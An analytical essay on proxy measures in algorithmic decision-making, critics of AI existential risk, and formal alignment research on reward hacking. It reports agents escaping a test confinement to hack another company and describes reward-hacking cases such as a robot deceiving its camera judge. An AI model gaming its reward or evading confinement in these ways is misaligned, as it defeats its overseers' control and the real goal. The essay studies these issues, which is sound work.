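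In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply the same ideas to algorithms that guide official decisions. They use *target misalignment* to mean a gap between what people intended an algorithm to predict and what it predicts. They treat validity as a precondition for fairness, because an algorithm that treats people equally on the outcome it predicts may still treat them unequally on the outcome it was meant to predict.

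One of their examples is the child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff want to protect children from both immediate danger and long-term neglect. If developers train an algorithm to predict only immediate danger, it may do very well in testing and still direct investigators away from children suffering long-term neglect. Economists call this *omitted payoff bias*. The harm comes from leaving out one goal, and it can occur even when the label measures the other very well.

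Past decisions can also distort the hotline's records, much as enrolment in the care programme distorted patients' costs. If investigators have often helped a certain kind of family, a model trained on the results will rate such families as low risk and recommend leaving the next one alone.

### Who chooses the proxy

The account so far describes measurement error, and a statistician could accept it without holding any view about power. AI ethics researchers also explain why institutions choose these measures and why the errors so often hurt the same people.

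Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that every assumption in a measurement model is a decision somebody made, usually without announcing it. A company that wants to hire good employees might use past salary to measure quality because it has the figures. Women and people of colour who earned less for the same work would then look like worse employees, even if no manager had decided that they were.

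Many known cases arose because the proxy was convenient. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) describes an algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned from earlier admissions decisions to reject women and members of racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud, which requires knowing what a claimant intended, but it instead used any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the department's algorithm made errors that varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability.

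Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that predictive systems can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting. An agency that can help only a tenth of the people who need help may buy software to choose that tenth, even though a larger budget would do more good.

The people being scored rarely take part in decisions or debates about the scores. Many school districts used teacher scores to decide who kept their job, often without giving teachers any way to challenge them. Jacobs and Wallach add that the use of mathematics can exclude people. The argument over COMPAS was about which kind of unfairness matters more. Defendants and their families had as much standing as anyone to answer that, but researchers conducted the argument in terms of error rates and predictive parity.

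On this account, a human decision causes the harm. Lum took the same view of the Oakland forecasts, telling Science News that the algorithm "did exactly what we asked" and writing that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records. The account fits the health-risk algorithm, whose developer greatly reduced the bias by choosing a different label. It fits the courts less well because no better label is available, so the decision that matters there is whether to score defendants at all.

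### If every measure is a proxy

A sceptic might reply that if a gap between a concept and its measure is enough to condemn an algorithm, it is enough to condemn most of science and administration too. Exams, for example, are a proxy for learning, and a thermometer reading is a proxy for illness.

Jacobs and Wallach accept that every measurement rests on assumptions, even height, since someone has to decide whether shoes and hair count. They say that validity is "always a matter of degree", and Coston and colleagues agree that perfect alignment is generally impossible. They therefore criticize errors that fall repeatedly on the same people. Errors in arrest records do this because they depend on where people live, and collecting more records does not correct them, whereas a ruler's random errors fall on everyone alike and tend to cancel out.

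Whether a measure is suitable also depends on its purpose. Standing height is a good measure for a medical chart, but a builder who uses it to place a kitchen counter for someone in a wheelchair will put the counter out of reach.

Some proxies pass these checks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare tool predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which is a stand-in for harm. Researchers found that children with high scores were more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Since the hospital records came from outside the child-welfare system, this is evidence that the score captures some danger to children. The finding does not rule out that officials are also too quick to remove children from poor families.

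The objection still has some force, because a matter of degree needs a threshold and neither paper gives one. Jacobs and Wallach say that people should not use a measure if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. That leaves the decision to people who may disagree about those values. The checks also require a second source of information, which may be missing where the proxy is most dangerous.

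### From a better label to no algorithm

The simplest remedy is to change what the tool predicts. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that some tools should predict only one type of crime, as existing tools for intimate partner violence do. This avoids mixing offences with very different arrest rates. Each city could also build its own tool, but most lack the data.

Before training anything, developers can check whether the label they have is close to the one they want. Coston and colleagues suggest that developers start with the question they would ask an oracle who knew the future, such as whether this child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Developers then list the outcomes they have data on. One is whether someone calls the hotline again, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour whatever the true risk. Another is whether officials remove the child,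 but the hotline has this information only for cases it investigates. The researchers avoid a pre-launch checklist because they don't want to treat the launch as already decided. They offer only an outline with invented answers, which is not evidence that the questions change what agencies do.

Coston's 2026 paper provides a statistical test of discriminant validity for models that already exist. The analyst picks one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not be predicting, such as race. They recalibrate the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that each prediction makes the best use of the information in the score. They then measure the prediction errors and test whether the unacceptable outcome is harder to predict than the acceptable ones. Passing the test is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the unacceptable outcome, but failing is inconclusive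 because the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the hardest outcome to predict for 45.7% of students, but failed for race, which was the easiest to predict for 91%. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

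The 91% is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because 93% of the students in this dataset were white. A score with no information could predict "probably white" for everyone and be nearly right 93% of the time, but it could do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a student's grades were above the median. Recalibration doesn't remove this advantage in predicting race. Another figure in the paper avoids the problem by comparing pairs of students. Given one white and one non-white student at random, the first model scored the white student higher 89% of the time, but given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it scored the student with better grades higher only 63% of the time. That is a good reason to worry about the model, although Coston notes that grades also depend on which school a student attended.

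Coston also tested COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The scores did not predict re-arrest convincingly better than they predicted whether a defendant was under 25. Under-25s were a minority of defendants, so the same caution applies. The result for race was extremely close, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Even a clear pass would have shown only that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict race, and re-arrest may still be a poor measure of crime. If a model keeps failing, Coston advises reconsidering the task instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

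Developers' tests will miss things that the people affected can see. A Universal Credit claimant knows that two monthly wages are not one month's income, and Wysocki's principal knew that the score contradicted what colleagues and parents had observed. An appeal lets such people correct a decision, and an agency that tracks appeals may notice that the measure itself is faulty. Coston and colleagues also want agencies to publish their answers to the validity questions, because otherwise outsiders can judge only whether a score looks plausible.

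A valid prediction may still do no good. A school may know which students are likely to drop out, for example, without knowing whom it can help, or how. Liu and colleagues argue that introducing an algorithm is a change of policy, and that institutions should judge it by what happens to people afterwards. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, but a study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts found little or no effect.

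The last remedy is to decline to build the system, or to stop using it. Coston and colleagues place their work in a long tradition of activists who refused technologies they considered harmful, and they want people to ask whether to build a system before asking how. For example, Californians voted down Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. Opponents cited the tools' inaccuracy and bias.

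New Jersey adopted a similar policy in 2017, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention there has since fallen by 67%. They warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms. Their comparison also exposes a difficulty with refusal, since a judge without an algorithm must still guess who will commit another crime, usually from the same arrest record.

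## Why many AI ethics researchers reject existential risk

Someone who blames unfair court scores on bad measures and careless institutions has no obvious reason to expect a more capable algorithm to wipe out humanity. Many AI ethics researchers actively argue against expecting this. They say that AI systems don't work well enough to be dangerous in that way, that talk of rogue AI hides the people responsible for harm, that the fear comes from a suspect ideology, and that companies use it to write their own rules. The first argument bears directly on the probability of a catastrophe, but a person could accept the other three and still think extinction quite likely.

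### Systems that do not work

Michigan used an algorithm called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, including that of Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) begins with Russell's case and argues that even critics of AI tend to assume it does what its sellers claim.

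Raji and colleagues apply this to the fear of losing control of AI. An agent can cause disaster by pursuing the wrong objective only if it is good at pursuing objectives. The fear therefore depends on the industry being able to get its systems to "execute on any clearly declared objectives", so that the main difficulty is choosing the objective. Raji and colleagues did not think the industry could do this. Their functionality argument is that if the danger is that AI will work too well, "it is a necessary precondition that it works at all".

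They borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, to describe criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. For example, disinformation researchers repeated corporate claims that software could steer votes, even though the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's product was barely better than chance at assigning personality scores.

The four researchers make the same criticism of their own field. Audits of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. One of the four, Andrew Selbst, had co-written an earlier article that assumed such predictions were at least statistically valid, and they cite it as an example of the mistake.

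To show how AI fails, they started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the product was said to use AI, machine learning or data, and a failure of the technology had caused the harm. They tagged each case with a cause, merged the tags into a taxonomy, and illustrated it with well-known examples.

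| Family | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in concept | Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from people's faces |
| | Impossible in practice | Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, which nobody has |
| Engineering | Design | A testing company looking for cheats classed 97% of its English exams in the UK as suspicious, and the government cancelled visas |
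| | Implementation | Idaho's formula for disability assistance used data so faulty that its builders threw out two-thirds of the records |
| | Missing safety features | A wave of the hand could silence a Nest smoke detector, and so could movements that nobody meant as a wave |
| After deployment | Robustness | Google answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things *not* to do |
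| | Adversarial attack | People have fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks |
| | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Communication | Overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor sold AI accounting software while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon marketed face recognition to police with a confidence threshold of 80% or 85%, then said police should use at least 95% |

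The researchers selected cases in which the technology had failed, so the 283 cases show how many ways AI can go wrong but not how often it does. Raji and colleagues don't calculate a failure rate, but the functionality argument needs something like one because it is a claim about what the industry as a whole can do.

The word "work" is also ambiguous. The taxonomy lists proxies under tasks that are impossible in practice, because developers who cannot observe what they care about end up representing it with "inappropriate proxies". But a system can be very good at pursuing an inappropriate proxy. The health-risk algorithm accurately predicted costs for both Black and White patients, which was its developer's declared objective. It failed patients even though it worked in the sense relevant to fears about misspecified objectives, which is that it achieved the objective it was given.

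Raji and colleagues leave the definition of functionality open because a vendor's specification may not solve the customer's problem. An open definition is sensible for consumer protection, since the buyer of a useless product doesn't care which engineer was at fault. But it weakens the argument about catastrophe. Idaho's formula is evidence that developers often cannot get systems to do what they specify, while an accurate predictor of the wrong quantity suggests that they sometimes can, and that the specification was the problem.

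The evidence also comes from the systems of its time. Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control "extremely premature" and thought it uncontroversial that such a situation was far off. This argument weakens as systems get better at doing what people ask, so its strength in 2026 depends on what newer systems can do.

### The people responsible

The March 2023 letter calling for a pause cited a 2021 critique of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already happening and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted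 regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including systems for telling real media from synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations.

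Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR, still make the argument about responsibility. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, they played clips from a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Sanders compared the problem to nuclear weapons. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal of Northeastern University, replied that nobody discusses nuclear weapons as if the bombs had agency. People decide how many to build and whether to use them. Maréchal thought the panel had attributed all the agency to an imagined future being and excused the people who build, deploy and profit from AI.

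Hanna also objected to a warning from one panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, about agents that companies design to act autonomously. Hanna said this drew attention away from the officials and managers who decide which critical systems to connect AI to. On this view, an agent can damage a power grid only if somebody has given it access, and whoever did so should be held accountable.

Others have recently made similar points about AI executives. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic talk about an existential threat as though they were "passive witnesses" to it. The computer scientist Talia Ringer argues that companies "launder responsibility" to their tools. The main example in Ringer (2026), *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, is mathematics, where companies have rushed out solutions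 to famous problems to advertise their products. Ringer attributes the damage to mathematicians to the companies' deliberate decisions, rather than seeing it as an inevitable result of more powerful AI.

In 2023, many executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Soon afterwards, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that people would know this wasn't "just theater" when the signatories quit their jobs and unplugged the data centres.

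These arguments concern blame, which doesn't settle how large a danger is. The owner of a dam is responsible if it bursts, but the people living below still need to know whether it will. People who fear extinction also don't generally excuse the companies. Krueger told the panel that building systems able to do everything people can do "is the goal of these AI companies", and Bender admitted that Krueger sounded as if he was holding them accountable.

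The argument does affect the size of the risk if people can always refuse to give an AI system dangerous access. An incident in July 2026 makes it harder to assume they can. Barrett writes that swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Ringer identifies the company as Hugging Face and notes that OpenAI had been testing the agents in a confined environment. OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did because it built them and chose to run the tests, but the agents still reached systems that the confinement should have kept them out of.

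### An idea's family tree

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object on more historical grounds. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also write that the AGI movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

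TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance humans with technology, singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Its adherents include both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who think it will kill everyone.

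Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions these rivals share, such as the belief that the future will get very strange very quickly. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas as holding them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to colonise space. Globaia, an organisation that has mapped the seven ideologies, adds a similar caveat to its summary of the paper. It interprets the paper's claim as being about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, and notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies.

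Even if the history is right, an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation. AI ethics researchers rightly use correlation to expose racial bias, because the method works regardless of why Galton wanted it. The claim that AI could cause extinction likewise needs an answer on its merits.

The intellectual origins of a claim can still matter as evidence about the people making it. If most people who fear extinction learned to fear it in the same small movement, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. A group's intellectual origins can also explain which harms it overlooks.

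Brennan thinks the quarrel is mainly about facts. Those who expect AI to drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, those who don't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether the philosophy matters, though, depends on how probable the catastrophe is. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. The expected loss among the eight billion people now alive is then 8,000 lives, which many ordinary dangers exceed. But if they also count 10⁵⁸ possible future people, a figure that Bender ridicules on her podcast, the expected loss is 10⁵² lives and outweighs everything else. At that probability, the case for prioritizing extinction rests almost entirely on longtermist philosophy. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss among people already alive is 800 million, which is reason to care even without a theory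 about future generations.

Brennan says that people who devote themselves to AI risk are generally thinking of something closer to the second situation, because they expect powerful AI soon. If so, Gebru and Torres's critique applies best to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of people.

Torres rejects the ideology but is not optimistic about technology. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

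Gebru and Torres also urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of on a presumably all-knowing system. This proposal does not depend on any historical argument. An engineer can test a braking system against a list of what it should do, but nobody can write such a list for a machine meant to do everything. Someone who feared extinction could accept this argument, and might consider it the best in the paper.

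### Who writes the rules

Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, interviewed Gebru for the news programme *Democracy Now!* on 1 October 2026, two days after President Trump signed voluntary safety standards with the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Gebru said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She said executives market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them "liable through existing laws".

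The functionality argument supports this. If the products are ordinary and faulty, ordinary law should be able to deal with them. Raji and colleagues explained how US law could do so. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose claims about a product mislead consumers, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury if consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury and no benefit outweighs it. ScaleFactor, which gave some customers accounting books full of errors, would be an obvious case.

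The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout makes the charge of capture in more detail in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She writes that AI companies announce that they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products", then ask for a regulator that deals only with AI, federal rules that override those of the states, and immunity from laws against collusion. In her view, all three requests "untether AI regulation from the law". Her argument doesn't depend on the danger being imaginary, because if the companies are telling the truth, they are admitting that they are on track to build illegal products.

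Critics of the industry disagree about whether existing law is enough. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare American technology policy to software that has been patched so often that programmers can no longer add to it. They argue that the government keeps relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, and that each new patch makes the next problem harder to solve. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Teachout, however, lists a dedicated regulator among the industry's demands. Such an agency can look like a form of regulatory capture or a remedy for it, depending on who would run it and what powers it would have.

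Liability law makes a company pay after it has done harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. This works well for harms like false accusations of fraud, which recur and leave people able to sue. It works less well for a disaster whose damages no company could pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Existing liability law is therefore a full answer only if extinction is not a serious prospect, which is the point in dispute.

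The blogger Scott Alexander replies to the charge of capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Several people have given up large sums to leave AI companies and warn about them. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

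This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and that the companies did not invent it. But Gebru does not claim that they invented it recently. In an interview published as Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI*, she recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. She interprets such warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if they don't. A person can believe that sincerely and still ask for rules that favour their own company. Alexander's evidence therefore refutes the claim that the warnings are a marketing trick, which some critics do make. When the extinction statement came out in 2023, Dylan Baker of DAIR called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday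 warning*. The evidence is much weaker against the narrower claim that companies are using a real fear to get weak regulation, which anyone can check by reading what the companies ask for.

### False, unproven or badly framed

These arguments often appear together, but the people who make them hold quite different views about the risk itself.

Gebru, Bender and Hanna think the threat is imaginary. Gebru told Duran that she spends her time telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she replies that they are asking the wrong person. She puts the burden of proof on those who predict such a machine, which is reasonable because the claim is extraordinary. Many alignment researchers would accept that burden but say their concerns don't depend on a godlike machine. *Concrete Problems*, for example, uses an office-cleaning robot that isn't clever.

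Bender, Hanna and Maréchal also give reasons for rejecting existential risk. At Sanders's event the physicist Max Tegmark compared superintelligent AI with people at a zoo, where the smartest species is outside the cages. Hanna answered that intelligence is hard to quantify and is not what makes one creature dominate another, and Bender noted that plenty of viruses and bacteria could kill us. Their reply to Tegmark is effective, but it is little comfort, because it means that something can be deadly without being intelligent. Maréchal argued that machines cannot replace everything a worker does, since much of a job consists of mentoring, negotiating and understanding other people. Maréchal also referred to an overwhelming scientific consensus against existential risk, but the survey Alexander cites shows no such consensus among AI researchers.

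Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for exposing overstated claims about AI, consider catastrophic misalignment unproven. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI like a separate species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists, but they don't mean that its effects will be small. That September, they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), where they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

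Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk". According to one summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, this means it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero. The same summary reports that they separate intelligence from power. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have accumulated tools and knowledge, not because their biology has changed much, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool. They predict that in fields like forecasting and persuasion, AI alone will not do meaningfully better than people working with AI.

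They also doubt that alignment is the right kind of solution. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes them comparing it to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". In their view, alignment researchers assume that AI will act on its own in high-stakes settings, but people don't run safety-critical systems that way. They would treat AI safety like cybersecurity, where engineers keep finding and fixing specific weaknesses and never expect to finish.

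The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superhuman AI soon, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among other things, it denies that one can class some risks as speculative and then give them low priority. It has a point, because "unproven" describes the evidence for a risk, and society often prepares for dangers that nobody has proved. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is still easier to revise than Gebru's, because it would lose one of its main supports if companies began letting AI systems act unsupervised in high-stakes settings.

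Ringer and Barrett object mainly to how executives describe the danger. Their objection would still apply if the danger were real, and would arguably be more serious, because the executives would then be knowingly creating it.

Other researchers want governments to address both kinds of risk. In June 2023 more than 150 people signed a statement from the FAccT conference calling on policymakers to use the tools their field already had to design, audit or resist AI systems. The signers included Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. After sharing the statement, Nelson quoted the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group held that present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both "warrant urgent attention", VentureBeat reported. It did not say how likely the uncertain hazards were, and a policymaker can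 act on its position without deciding how likely they are.

### Malfunction or pursuit

All of these views are compatible with accepting that AI systems can pursue the wrong quantity. Kristian Lum described such a case when she said the Oakland crime-forecasting algorithm did what its users asked. Reward hacking is a harder case because the system itself finds the shortcut.

Ringer comes close to describing it when discussing the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. "Some of the tests were too hard," Ringer writes, "so the tools found a way" out. In that account, the agents could not complete their task as intended, so they did something else. Ringer still holds OpenAI responsible, which is consistent with that account.

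By contrast, Bender called agents "synthetic text extruding machines" on the podcast, and said people have connected them to other software so that "random actions" take place in the world. If she is right, an agent that breaks into another company's computers has malfunctioned, and a more reliable agent would do so less often. But if the agent was pursuing something, as in Ringer's account, a more capable one might succeed more often.

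## How alignment researchers explain proxy failure

Alignment researchers attribute proxy failure to a system's pursuit of the proxy. In their account, a designer wants one thing but supplies a reward that only approximates it, then trains a system to find whatever scores highest.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) collect examples of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A robot meant to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the system judging it. An evolutionary process meant to design an oscillator instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. Each system raised the score its designers had given it, so none of them malfunctioned.

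On this account, proxy failure requires only a gap between the proxy and the target, and a search good enough to find that gap. The system does not have to be conscious, resent its designers or want to deceive anyone.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimise. They worked in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems on rewards. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions. Let *P*(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and *T*(π) the total true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

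*P*(π′) > *P*(π) but *T*(π′) < *T*(π).

In words, the system can do better on the proxy by doing worse at what matters.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, because the uncounted kitchen is worth no more than either counted room.

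The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 point on the proxy. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic scores an average of only 0.5, even though it cleans an average of 1.5 rooms a day instead of 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same whatever the system does. Hackable means that some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Total reward depends only on how often the system takes each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for that action. Outside the two exceptions, some change in those frequencies will therefore raise one total and lower the other.

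The proof shows that almost every proxy anyone would use is hackable. A proxy is hackable if some change in behavior would raise its score while making the true outcome worse, even if training never finds that change or the loss is small. The researchers call their definitions conservative for this reason.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a baseline policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. The proxy counts as hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the baseline. For example, suppose the baseline is a housekeeper who cleans each of three rooms on a random half of days, averaging 1.5 rooms a day. A robot that maximises the attic-only proxy might clean just one room, so that proxy is hackable. The proxy for the attic and bedroom is not hackable, because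 a robot that maximises it will clean at least two rooms.

### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when a system is bound to make a bad trade. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. People give a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy for as long as it can.

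Alignment researchers give the example of a website's recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers use the sum of revenue and engagement as a proxy. The site's true value is the sum of all four attributes. To represent users' limited attention, the example assumes that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100.

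Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that none can fall below zero. The table shows how these amounts change as the system shifts attention towards the proxy.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
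| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the site starts with very little revenue or engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5, further optimisation keeps raising the proxy but lowers the true value, until the site is worse than it was at the start.

Diversity and well-being end at zero because, as long as any of either is left, the system can raise the proxy by giving up a little of it and shifting the attention to revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system's changes ever converge on a fixed state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum.

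Their main theorem is that a robot that pushes its proxy to the limit will eventually bring true value below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot searches.

The guarantee also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because each extra unit of something like revenue adds less value or requires giving up more of everything else. Without this condition, the guarantee can fail. For example, someone who cares only about the total in two bank accounts loses nothing if a robot fills one by overdrawing the other.

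The theorem gives a reason to worry about any incomplete proxy, such as the child-welfare score that covers immediate danger but not long-term neglect. But it assumes a robot that never stops and a proxy that nobody revises. It also gives no rate for the decline, so the website's managers might have plenty of time to notice that users are unhappy.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for the same pattern in trained agents. They used simulations of road traffic, a government's response to COVID, and insulin treatment for diabetes, along with the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty rewards, trained agents of different sizes on each one, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

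Some of the rewards included the right factors but weighted them wrongly, which the researchers call *misweighting*. For example, a traffic reward might penalise acceleration too lightly and so lead to more carbon emissions. Other rewards had the wrong *scope*, meaning they measured the right thing in too few places. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

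In *ontological misspecification*, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. One traffic reward replaced commuting time with average speed, a seemingly similar measure. When agents controlled a car trying to join a highway, smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger agents stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

To see why this scored well, suppose that 20 cars average 50 miles per hour if one of them merges. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can travel at 60. The average rises to 57 miles per hour, even though one car will never arrive.

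As agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of the five, it fell suddenly, at the size where agents switched to a different strategy. The researchers call these changes *phase transitions* and warn that extending the trend from smaller agents could not have predicted them. Testing the proxy in advance might not have helped much either, because in most cases it was strongly correlated with the true reward.

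The researchers designed the rewards to be faulty, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. In one version of *Riverraid*, they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. The larger agents survived longer and scored more points. The agents were small by today's standards, and the experiments now matter mainly as an early demonstration that greater capability can make a faulty reward more harmful.

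Ontological misspecification is alignment researchers' closest term for using cost in place of medical need. Pan and colleagues did the reverse in a diabetes simulation, using a medical measure of the patient's risk as a proxy for the expected cost of treatment. They treated cost as the true reward because a poorer patient may choose the cheapest plan over the safest one. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made their treatment more expensive overall at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit.

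Obermeyer's team would have called the medical measure the target and cost the proxy. Either choice is defensible, but someone has to decide which measure is the target before anyone can say that an agent has hacked its reward, and the formal work begins after that decision.

### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The website in the example improved before it declined, and trained agents often follow the same pattern. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward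 measures how much the two differ.

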